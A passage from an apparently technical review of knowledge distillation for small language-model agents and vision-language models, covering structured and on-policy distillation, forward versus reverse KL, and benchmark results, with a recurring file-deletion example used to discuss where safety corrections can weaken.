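The larger agents did worse than the reasoning-only students on MATH500, which comes from the same source as the mathematics training problems. Even with both additions, the 3B agent scored 60.2% against the reasoning-only student's 61.8%, and the 7B agent scored 67.8% against 72.6%. Kang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Qwen's earlier training, which had prepared the models well for solving this kind of problem in writing. The two smallest agents did better than their reasoning-only counterparts.

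Some problems are also better solved by reasoning than by running code. When asked for the angle whose sine is −1/2, the 3B agent ran a line of Python and got −0.5236. The task required an exact answer, and the agent wrongly converted the decimal to 5π/6 instead of −π/6. The reasoning-only student got the right answer from the properties of the sine function. *Agentic-R1* (2025) describes a student that learns both approaches and chooses between them, using tools for arithmetic and algorithmic problems and written reasoning for abstract ones.

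The agents frequently wrote programs that did not run, and smaller students did so more often. More knowledge of programming did not seem to solve this. Replacing the 1.5B student with a version of Qwen specialised in code lowered the average from 30.6% to 29.5%. A teacher specialised in code raised the ordinary student's average only to 30.9%.

The small agents also searched too little. They often relied on the first document they found, even when it did not contain the answer, while the larger ones tended to search again. The first-thought prefix made this worse, because a student that starts by writing a plan may include facts it should have looked up. One question was who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. The student trained on prefixed runs wrote from memory that Euclid founded geometry, then searched for where Euclid had lived. The search returned Euclid, Ohio, and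 the student then looked for that city's founder. The student trained without the prefix began by searching for the founder of geometry.

Imitation makes this kind of error likely, because a student can copy its teacher's habit of stating facts from memory without having learned the facts. The training loss rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's sentence, whether or not the student has learned the fact it states.

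### Separate treatment of thoughts and actions

Kang and colleagues sum the loss over thoughts and actions without distinguishing between them. Thoughts are usually much longer, so they can dominate the total. Suppose a 50-token thought has a loss of 0.1 per token, or 5.0 in all, and is followed by the action in the table above, which has a loss of 1.02. The action then makes up about 17% of the total, although it is the only part that affects the file.

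Structured Agent Distillation, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives the two parts separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_r\sum_t m_r(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_S\big)+\lambda_a\sum_t m_a(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_S\big)$$

The mask *m<sub>r</sub>*(*t*) is 1 when token *t* belongs to a thought, and *m<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) is 1 when it belongs to an action. Both are 0 for observations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, so the method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The weights *λ<sub>r</sub>* and *λ<sub>a</sub>* set the relative importance of thoughts and actions.

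Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1, so splitting the sum in two would change nothing by itself. The split matters because, for actions, they compare teacher and student only over the vocabulary of possible actions. Suppose a student gives `search` a probability of 0.06 and `pickup` 0.02, with the rest going to ordinary words. Among actions alone, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Training can then focus on which action to choose, separately from whether to act or write more text. The method also starts with short, simple runs and moves on to more complex ones.

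The researchers tested it on shopping in a simulated web store, on HotPotQA and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, averaged over five runs. The baseline is the best of three distillation methods that treat all parts of a run alike.

| Student | Baseline | Structured Agent Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120M | 39.4% | 43.7% | 71.2% |
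| GPT-2, 340M | 52.1% | 56.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-2, 760M | 60.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| OPT, 1.3B | 47.8% | 52.3% | 76.5% |
| OPT, 6.7B | 62.8% | 67.1% | 76.5% |
| LLaMA, 7B | 64.2% | 68.0% | 75.3% |

The gain is consistently around four points. However, the 340M student trained on actions alone had a success rate of 49.5% in one of the paper's tests and 52.7% in another. That difference is nearly as large as the gain, which makes the gain less certain. The models are also several generations old, and a current student that can already call tools might benefit less.

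In both tests, training on thoughts alone (52.7% and 53.4%) worked better than training on actions alone, and training on both worked best. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that their coding student did much worse when they removed the teacher's reasoning. The exact balance between thoughts and actions mattered little. Halving the weight on thoughts lowered the success rate by half a point, and doubling it lowered the rate by 0.2 points.

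### The capacity gap

The ALFWorld results also illustrate the capacity gap, the difference between what the teacher can do and what a model of the student's size can learn to do from the same runs. With Structured Agent Distillation, the smallest GPT-2 student scored 27.5 points below its teacher, and the largest scored 6.4 points below. A smaller model can store fewer facts and does less computation per token. If the teacher's next action depends on a fact or reasoning step that the student cannot reproduce, the student can only memorise the action or guess. *SOD* (2026) reports that, early in training, small students that diverge from the teacher tend to stay wrong, so one missing fact or reasoning step can ruin the rest of a run.

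The capacity gap may be one reason some of the strongest agents have been poor teachers. A stronger teacher may take larger steps, write out less of its reasoning or rely more on its memory, all of which make its runs harder for a small student to learn from.

One response is to choose runs that suit the student. If the teacher has solved the same task several times, a developer can calculate how likely the student is to produce each solution before training on it. *SmartAD* (Tang and Zhao, 2026) has the teacher produce several correct runs for each question, then trains the student on the one it was most likely to produce itself. This is the run with the lowest negative log-likelihood, the same quantity as in the example above.

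*LARK* (2026), which applies a similar idea to written reasoning, describes such choices with a weight *q<sub>k</sub>* for each of the *K* available solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\ell(\theta,y_k),\qquad \sum_k q_k=1,\quad q_k\ge 0$$

where *ℓ*(*θ*, *y<sub>k</sub>*) is the student's average cost per token on solution *y<sub>k</sub>*. Ordinary training gives every solution the weight 1/*K*. Choosing a single run gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0.

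Selecting runs by total loss can give different results from selecting them by average loss per token. Suppose one correct run has 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.6, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.3. The first has the lower total (24 against 30) despite its higher average. Selection by total loss favours short runs, which may leave out checks.

Even with averaging, this kind of selection favours whatever the student already tends to do. Suppose the file-management teacher clears the same folder three times. In one run it deletes the old file immediately, and in the other two it checks the file's details before archiving it. All three runs pass an outcome check. If the untrained student is inclined to delete files without checking, it will probably assign the first run the highest probability, and the selection will discard the two careful runs. Tang and Zhao's experiments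 could not reveal this effect because they used factual questions and mathematics problems, where the agent has nothing to delete. A developer who wants the student to learn a cautious habit it lacks may have to train it on runs to which it assigns low probability.

The other part of SmartAD is a weighted loss, which counts actions and the final decision more heavily than the reasoning in between. If the action in the earlier example had a weight of 3, its share of the total loss would rise from 17% to 38%. For a safety-critical choice such as `archive` or `delete`, the extra weight could help if the teacher chose well, but it would also make the student learn a bad choice more firmly. With 1.5B and 3B students, the combination of selected runs and weighted loss outperformed every method that Tang and Zhao compared it with.

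Giving an action extra weight still doesn't ensure that the student takes it for the right reason. For example, `archive_file` might nearly always follow `stat_file` in the training runs. The student can then reach a low loss by learning that order and ignoring the details `stat_file` returns, such as whether the file has a backup. It would archive correctly until those details called for a different action.

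Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, point out a related weakness in standard distillation. It trains the student to imitate everything the teacher writes, even though the harness, the software around the model, stays in place and already does part of the work. The student mainly needs to learn what the harness cannot do for it, such as acting correctly on the information the harness provides. The researchers compare the actions that the same teacher chooses with and without that information, and train the student to prefer the action chosen with it. For example, if the file-management teacher archives a file when it can read "No backup" and deletes it when it cannot, the student learns to archive the file when that line appears. The researchers drop any pair whose preferred action contradicts the harness's records. They score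 these preferences after the student's own reasoning rather than the teacher's, and combine the method with on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own attempts. On several tests with long tasks, the combination did better than on-policy distillation alone.

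## Training on the student's own attempts with the teacher's corrections

A student trained on its teacher's recorded runs encounters only situations the teacher got into, so it gets no practice recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student act during training while the teacher scores each token the student writes.

### How errors compound

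Suppose an agent chooses correctly at 98% of steps, and any wrong choice makes it fail the task. If the steps are independent, it completes 36% of 50-step tasks (0.98<sup>50</sup>). To complete 90% of them, it would have to choose correctly at 99.8% of steps.

Real steps are not independent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is

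$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J*(π) is the student's expected total cost, *J*(π\*) is the teacher's, and each of the *T* steps costs at most 1. The error rate *ε* is the probability that the student departs from the teacher's choice in a situation from the teacher's own runs. The square arises because the student can slip at any of *T* steps and may then do everything wrong for the rest of the run. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 50, the bound allows 2.5 extra mistakes per run, whereas independent slips would add only 0.05.

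Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. In each round, the student acts, an expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on all the situations collected so far. The student's total penalty now exceeds the expert's by roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

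If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If it cannot, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. For example, an agent can move a file back from the wrong folder but can't restore the only copy after deleting it, so training on the student's own mistakes offers less protection against that deletion.

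### Scoring the student's own tokens

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, describes how to apply this idea to language models:

1. The student attempts a task. If it is an agent, it calls tools and receives observations as usual.
2. The teacher reads the record and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. It writes nothing itself.
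3. The training program gives each token the score log *p<sub>T</sub>* − log *p<sub>S</sub>*, which is negative if the teacher considers the token less likely than the student does.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then makes new attempts.

The guide compares on-policy distillation to a chess lesson in which a strong player grades each of the beginner's own moves. Reinforcement learning from results is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely contain the positions a beginner gets into.

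In the version the guide describes, each score covers only the next token, not what happens later. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the words that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. By the same logic, if the file-management agent wrongly notes that a backup exists and repeats this in its closing report, the teacher may penalize only the original note.

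### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. Suppose the file-management teacher archives an old file or flags it for review about equally often, and almost never deletes it. Neither of two small students can match it exactly:

| | Archive | Flag | Delete | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
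| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | | |
| Student A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.22** | 0.88 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.29 | **0.60** |

Forward KL, Σ *p<sub>T</sub>* ln(*p<sub>T</sub>*/*p<sub>S</sub>*), averages over the teacher's choices. It heavily penalises student B for rarely flagging files, because the teacher flags them half the time. Student A's deletions barely affect the sum, because the teacher's probability of deleting is only 0.001. Student A therefore has the lower forward KL, even though it deletes one file in five.

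Reverse KL, Σ *p<sub>S</sub>* ln(*p<sub>S</sub>*/*p<sub>T</sub>*), averages over the student's choices. Student A's deletions now contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.001), or 1.06, which outweighs all the other terms. Student B, which deletes no more often than the teacher, has the lower reverse KL.

Training on the teacher's text minimises forward KL on average. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which is the average of the token scores above, weighted by the student's probabilities, with the sign reversed. Student A's `archive` and `flag` each score +0.22 and its `delete` scores −5.30. Their weighted average is −0.88, so the reverse KL is 0.88.

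Reverse KL makthe student avoid actions that the teacher would almost never take, but it doesn't preserve everything the teacher does. Student B, for example, has nearly stopped asking a person to decide. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most for small students, because a student that could match the teacher exactly would have a divergence of zero in either direction.

### Weighting the corrections step by step

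*SOD* tested on-policy distillation on agents with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that could run Python code, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. In ordinary written reasoning, a student drifts away from its teacher gradually, but one bad tool call can add a misleading result to everything the student reads afterwards. The researchers saw disagreement between student and teacher rise sharply as such errors accumulated. The teacher's predictions also became more uncertain and erratic, so the researchers doubted that its scores were still useful by then.

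Their method gives less weight to steps where teacher and student disagree more than they did at the start. Leaving out a tiny constant, the weight of step *k* simplifies to

$$w_k=\min\left(\frac{d_1}{d_k},\;1.2\right)$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the average size of the token scores in that step, ignoring their signs. The first step always has a weight of 1. If the averages over three steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.25, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.8, so the teacher regains most of its influence once the student recovers.

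The researchers combined this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The student makes 16 attempts at each task, a program checks the answers, and training favours attempts that did better than the group's average. Weak students often fail all 16 attempts, and because the rewards are then equal, they learn nothing from GRPO. The teacher's scores still provide guidance in these cases. The table shows average scores on two mathematics competitions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test.

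| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Imitation of recorded runs | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Reinforcement learning and unweighted teacher scores | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| SOD | 24.2% | 43.0% |

The teacher scored 61.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the imitation students trained on only 3,000 runs. The methods in the last three rows started with those students and trained them on up to 30,000 more tasks.

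The teacher's scores mattered far more than the reinforcement learning (GRPO). The larger SOD student scored 40.8% without GRPO and 25.4% without the teacher. Students trained with GRPO alone gradually stopped using tools over several steps. Ignoring the teacher completely after the first failed tool call worked worse than giving every step equal weight, probably because the student then never learned to recover. All the models were from the Qwen3 family and their only tool was a Python interpreter, so the results may not hold for agents that browse the web or manage files.

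The weighting could also weaken a safety-relevant correction. Suppose the disagreement in the first step averages 0.1 per token. In the second step, the student writes a 50-token thought with the same average disagreement and then the token `delete`, which scores −5.3. The average for that step rises to 0.2, so SOD would halve the penalty for deleting. The formula cannot distinguish disagreement caused by an unreliable teacher from disagreement caused by a harmful action.

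### Turning the teacher's tool use into a reward

A developer who has the teacher's runs but not its probabilities can still use them to judge the student's attempts. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, combined three rewards:

$$R=w_cR_c+w_aR_a+w_vR_v$$

*R<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if the student's final answer matches the teacher's, *R<sub>a</sub>* is 1 if the student used the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order, and *R<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if every tool call ran without an error. Each is 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set their relative importance. The researchers kept only teacher runs with correct answers and trained the student with GRPO.

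Rewarding only correct answers led small models to avoid tools, while requiring the teacher's exact sequence of calls led them to make more and more invalid calls. MENTOR takes an approach between these two. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the students trained only on mathematics. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. The last two columns show its results on tasks and tools it had not trained on.

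| Training | Mathematics | Tool calling (BFCL v4) | Questions requiring a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| Imitation | 22.5% | 26.5% | 14.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 26.1% | 32.9% | 18.9% |
| Reward for the teacher's exact sequence | 26.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| MENTOR | 28.6% | 33.5% | 20.7% |

Imitation improved tool calling by only 0.1 points, while every form of reinforcement learning improved it by at least 6.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from practice with feedback, and the teacher's choice of tools added relatively little. MENTOR scored 0.6 points higher on BFCL than training with the reward for correct answers. That lead is smaller than the 2-point difference between MENTOR's own BFCL scores in this comparison (33.5%) and in another of the paper's experiments (31.5%).

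In file management, these rewards would overlook some important differences. If the teacher called `stat_file` and then `archive_file`, a student that archived the file first and checked its details afterwards would receive the full reward. A more cautious student that also called `flag_for_review` would lose *R<sub>a</sub>*, because the teacher hadn't used that tool. A successful deletion counts as a valid call.

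### Use by model developers

Several companies use on-policy distillation in released models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, in two phases. The models first trained on the outputs of larger ones. They then generated their own responses, and training brought their logits closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process used for the largest models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes the same two phases for small vision-language models.

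In a comparison that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the Qwen3 report, a student that had learned from teacher outputs scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own replication, the company estimated that on-policy distillation used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the same score by training on more recorded outputs. That estimate depends on extrapolating how the student would have improved with five times as much data.

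The small Qwen3 models skip the four-stage training process, which includes reinforcement learning on tool use in real environments and on human preferences. They instead learn the results of that training from the teacher's outputs and probabilities. Their developer can therefore also avoid most of the cost of safety training, but has less direct evidence of how each small model responds to it.

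Other developers use the method to combine specialists of similar size. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for areas such as coding, web search, mathematics and safety. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a single student on its own attempts, with corrections from all of these teachers. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the best teacher's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it reached only 45.4% against the best teacher's 51.7%, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The report's before-and-after table covers twelve tests, none of which measures safety.

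Students learn more easily from specialist teachers derived from the same model as they were. *MOPD* (2026), a follow-up to the MiMo work, measured an initial reverse KL of only about 0.04 per token with such teachers, and training was smooth. A small student learning from a much larger model usually starts with a higher KL.

In these systems, one teacher scores each task. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a recent model for semiconductor engineering, has four teachers, and the task's category determines which one scores the student. If a coding task leads the student to delete a directory, the coding teacher scores that step, even if the developer has also trained a safety teacher that would penalize it more heavily. The correction could therefore be too weak if the coding teacher is itself careless about such actions.

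### When the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher can give poor guidance in situations it would never have reached itself. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student mainly on mathematics problems that it usually or sometimes failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. They suggest that when a solution contains a mistake, the teacher may continue from it instead of correcting it. The same training program raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% for a weaker student on easier problems.

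The size of the effect is uncertain. One main test had only 30 problems, and three training runs with different seeds changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The researchers also left out a ninth configuration, whose improvement they attributed to recovery from earlier damage.

In agent tasks, too, the teacher's weaknesses can undo what the student has learned. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed students that at first did better than their teachers on some tasks. On tasks the teacher never solved, the success rate later fell from its peak by 27.4 points for a Qwen student and 22.1 points for a Gemma student, but it stayed near its peak on tasks the teacher always solved. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher improved by reinforcement learning gave worse guidance than one with 1.7 billion parameters.

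Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, dispute that the main problem is unfamiliar situations. They took the points where a student disagreed most with its teacher and had the teacher finish the run from each point eight times. In ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, the teacher succeeded in 44.2% of these attempts, while the student had succeeded from 39.9% of the same points. In ScienceWorld, which simulates experiments, the figures were 27.5% and 18.6%. Yet students trained on the teacher's scores ran out of turns in about a third of new runs in both environments.

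The researchers attribute this to scoring one token at a time. Looking around again seems reasonable at any single step, so the teacher doesn't penalise it, and the student learns to delay until it runs out of turns. Still, the teacher's advantage in ALFWorld was only about four points, and it succeeded 63.1% of the time when it started tasks from the beginning. Harder tasks and fewer remaining turns may explain part of that drop, but the figures don't rule out that unfamiliar situations also hurt the teacher.

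Zhao and Yu retrained the teacher to score tokens as it would if it could see the shortest successful continuation. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with this teacher scored 81.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 65.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Across twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment, the method beat the best of three alternatives by an average of 12.8 points, although each result comes from a single training run.

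The retraining works partly by lowering the teacher's scores for hedging and searching. Looking again wastes a turn in a simulated home, but on a shared drive a second look, such as a call to `stat_file`, may reveal that a backup is missing. If the training tasks never penalize haste, a teacher retrained this way could teach its students to skip safety checks.

### Combining scores with outcome checks

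*DiffGate* (2026) responds to misleading scores by checking whether each run succeeded and applying the teacher's scores only to runs that failed. It found that correct and incorrect mathematics solutions showed almost the same average disagreement between teacher and student, and that the largest disagreements often fell on ordinary words unrelated to the error. This counts against using disagreement alone to decide how much to trust the teacher, as SOD does. However, the finding may not carry over to SOD, which compares steps within a run and trains students that use tools.

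*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) instead adds up the teacher's scores over a run and compares the total with the result. It keeps an update only if that update would move the student towards a correct answer or away from an incorrect one.

Both methods can remove the corrections that on-policy distillation makes possible. Suppose the file-management student clears a folder by deleting a file that has no backup, and the outcome check confirms only that the folder is empty. The teacher gives the deletion a very low score. DiffGate would ignore that score because the run succeeded. The other method would discard it if it made the run's total negative, since the update would move the student away from a result the check marked correct. A developer could avoid this by making the check also fail any run that includes a forbidden action, but would have to list those actions in advance.

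### Access and cost

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. If a closed teacher returns only text, a developer can use only recorded runs or rewards such as MENTOR's. Differences between the models' token vocabularies cause further problems, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

The method can take less computing than reinforcement learning to reach a given score, but it takes far more than imitating an existing set of runs. In the SOD experiments, imitation took a few hours on eight GPUs. Unweighted on-policy distillation took 36 hours for the smaller student and 44 for the larger, and SOD took about as long. The student has to carry out every run and wait for its tools, and the teacher has to process the result, so the time and computing needed are especially high for long tasks.

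Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes more computing resources than comparing them only for the tokens the student chose. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes making the full comparison for a 250-billion-parameter student with several teachers. In one arrangement, the system had to move the student off the GPUs at each step to make room for a teacher, then load the student again.

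### Which bad steps the teacher can correct

For safety, the main advantage over imitation is that the teacher can respond to bad habits it doesn't share. If a teacher never deletes files, its runs contain no examples of what to do when about to delete one. But if the student deletes a file during training, it is penalized directly because the teacher assigns that action a low probability.

This works only if the teacher assigns the action a low probability. Suppose the teacher deletes files without backups 30% of the time and the student does so 10% of the time. The score for `delete` is then ln(0.3/0.1), or +1.1, and training makes the student delete more often. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view, but this doesn't protect against the teacher's own mistakes.

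The teacher's score for an action also depends on the thoughts the student wrote before it. If the student has written that a file is obsolete and safely backed up, the teacher may give deletion a much higher probability than it would after its own investigation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' results on mistaken solutions suggest this risk is real, though they tested only mathematics.

The teacher can correct the student's behaviour only in situations the student reaches during training. If the student deletes a file once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts at each of 20 tasks will probably include no deletion to penalise. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary helps, because it also covers actions the student could have taken but did not. It still cannot cover situations that never came up. Similarly, the teacher can pass on a refusal only if the training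 tasks include requests it would refuse. A developer who wants these corrections therefore has to include dangerous situations in the training tasks. The student will carry out some of its mistakes there, so it should work on disposable copies of files.

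## Teaching small models to interpret images

A vision-language model can misread an image before it starts to reason about it. To teach a small model to interpret images, developers train it on text that a teacher model wrote about images, train it to match the teacher's probabilities, or have the teacher score its answers. These methods are also used for text, but with images the teacher may detect details that the student cannot, or may not receive the image at all.

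### Training on what a teacher writes about pictures

LLaVA's teacher, a text-only version of GPT-4, never saw the pictures it wrote about. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that no strong vision-language teacher was publicly available at the time. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the picture shows people with luggage around a car. GPT-4 received five captions, such as "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and a list of objects with coordinates. The entry `person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]` places one person between 68% and 77% of the way across the picture and between 24% and 69% of the way down. GPT-4 then wrote three kinds of training example:

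- **Conversation:** a question about the type of vehicle, with the answer that it is a black SUV.
- **Description:** an account of three people standing to the left, in the middle and to the right, all packing the car together.
- **Reasoning:** a question about the challenge these people face, with the answer that they have to fit a lot of luggage into one car.

The captions gave the car's colour and type, and the coordinates gave the people's positions. But neither showed whether all three people were helping to pack, so GPT-4 guessed.

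During training, the small model receives the image instead of the captions and coordinates, and the imitation loss applies equally to the guess about packing and the colour of the car.

The dataset contains 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples, based on about 80,000 pictures. People wrote only a few examples for GPT-4 to follow. Training on the full dataset raised LLaVA's score relative to GPT-4 from 21.5% to 85.1%, while training on the conversations alone raised it to 73.8%. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and may have scored LLaVA higher for writing like it. On a more varied set of 24 pictures, LLaVA scored 67.3%. When Liu and colleagues showed it a picture of a fridge containing strawberries and yogurt and asked if there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it wrongly said yes.

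*To See is to Believe* (2023) shows incorrect questions and answers from LLaVA's training data. To address this, it used GPT-4V, which can see pictures, to write new questions and answers. Adding the old LLaVA data to the new set improved the results further, despite the errors in the old data.

Current teacher models can process images, and their students can come close to them on a narrow task. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to answer 3,000 questions about charts from the ChartQA collection. They then trained the 2-billion-parameter version on the 2,402 solutions with correct answers. The student's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 66.8% to 84.0%, compared with 84.4% for the teacher. On two other sets of chart questions, the student's scores changed by only 2 to 5 points.

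### Matching the teacher's probabilities and features

A developer who can run the teacher can also train the student to match what the teacher computes internally. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-KD*, combined four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\gamma\Big(1-\frac{R_S\cdot R_T}{\|R_S\|\,\|R_T\|}\Big)$$

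*L*<sub>text</sub> is the ordinary loss on the answer in the dataset. *L*<sub>answer</sub> is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student at each token of that answer. *L*<sub>image</sub> is the same divergence at the positions that hold the image patches, where the language model also computes next-token probabilities but writes no text. In the last term, *R<sub>S</sub>* and *R<sub>T</sub>* are tables of how similar each patch is to every other patch in the student's and teacher's outputs. If the teacher's outputs for a cup and its handle are similar to each other but different from those for the tabletop, the student lowers this loss by matching that pattern. The researchers set *α* and *β* to 1 and *γ* to 0.5.

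The teacher used a Qwen1.5 language model with 4 billion parameters and averaged 65.0% on ten tests. A student with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 54.7% after ordinary training and 57.9% after distillation, using the same 1.2 million examples. But the distilled student went through the larger part of the data twice, and the other went through it once. When both went through it once, distillation added 1.2 points.

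Most of the benefit came from matching the answers. In the final stage, matching the image positions added 0.5 points, and matching the similarity tables added another 0.2. The teacher and student shared an image encoder that stayed unchanged during training, so the student could learn to use its visual information better, but its encoder did not pick up finer detail. The student's score on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see absent objects, rose from 83.7% to 85.9%.

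A 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher on the tests than the 4-billion one but produced a weaker student (57.4%). In *LLaVA-CKD* (2026), a successor, the student learns first from a medium-sized model and then from the large teacher.

More recent models have shown larger gains. In *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026), distillation from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL raised the 2-billion-parameter version's average score from 67.3% to 76.7%, slightly above the teacher's 76.3%. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the training data rather than from the teacher. On HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, the student gained 15.5 points.

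### Scoring the student's own answers

On-policy distillation works with images much as it does with text, except that both models also receive the picture. Yang and colleagues tested this on ChartQA with the same two Qwen3-VL models. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues, who used different tests.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Training data | Baseline | Distilled student | Teacher's score |
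|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 2B | 3,000 chart questions | 66.8% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Matching probabilities and features | Qwen1.5 4B | Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1.2 million examples | 54.7% | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Scoring the student's answers | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 2B | 300 chart questions | 66.8% | 82.6% | 84.4% |

With a tenth of the questions, on-policy distillation came within 1.4 points of imitation. When both methods used 300 questions, it led by 2.7 points, but the imitation student had trained on them for too long. A shorter run raised that student's score to 81.6% and reduced the lead to about one point.

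Imitation did better on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. With 900 problems, the imitation student solved 48.1% and the on-policy student 40.2%. Most of the difference came from solutions that reached the length limit before giving an answer. The teacher left 22% of its solutions unfinished, but the imitation student wasn't trained on those because the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. When they kept every finished solution, right or wrong, the imitation student still solved 47.3%.

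The untrained student finished 65% of its solutions and the on-policy student finished 63%, so on-policy training did not correct the existing tendency to leave solutions unfinished. It could also bring that tendency back. A student that finished 76% of its solutions after imitation finished 62% after further on-policy training. When the teacher took over the on-policy student's unfinished solutions after the first 256 tokens, it completed 34% of them, compared with 90% for solutions that the student had finished. The unfinished solutions may have been for harder problems, which could explain part of this difference.

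Qwen's developers used on-policy distillation to transfer reasoning more than vision. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, this stage used only text data and trained only the language part of the small models. The developers report that it greatly improved the models' reasoning about images as well as text. The models learned to interpret pictures at other stages, partly from labels that an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, helped produce. Qwen2.5-VL identified objects in unlabelled pictures, then it and other detection software located them, and a filter removed doubtful results.

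A student model may learn little about using images even when its training tasks include them. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly the student's tokens depended on the image by having the teacher score them with the normal image and with a version whose fine detail had been destroyed. Only a minority of tokens depended on the image. During training, accuracy rose steadily, but reliance on the image stayed nearly flat. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) attributes this problem to the training objective, which compares only the models' predictions and not the visual evidence behind them. A student can therefore match the teacher's answer about a chart by guessing a typical value instead of reading the bars.

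### Corrections that do not reach the student

Very small students can score far below their teachers. In *Hide to See* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 53.7%. With a plain form of distillation, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 48.7% and a 2-billion-parameter student averaged 31.3%.

One reason may be that the teacher corrects the student on the basis of details that the student cannot make out. Xue, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What the Student Can See*, give the example of a diagram in which the teacher reads an angle as 65° and the student reads it as 55°. They write the teacher's probabilities as the student's own plus a correction *g*, and then replace *g* with a reduced version *ĝ*:

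$$p_T=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_S+g)\quad\longrightarrow\quad q=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_S+\hat g)$$

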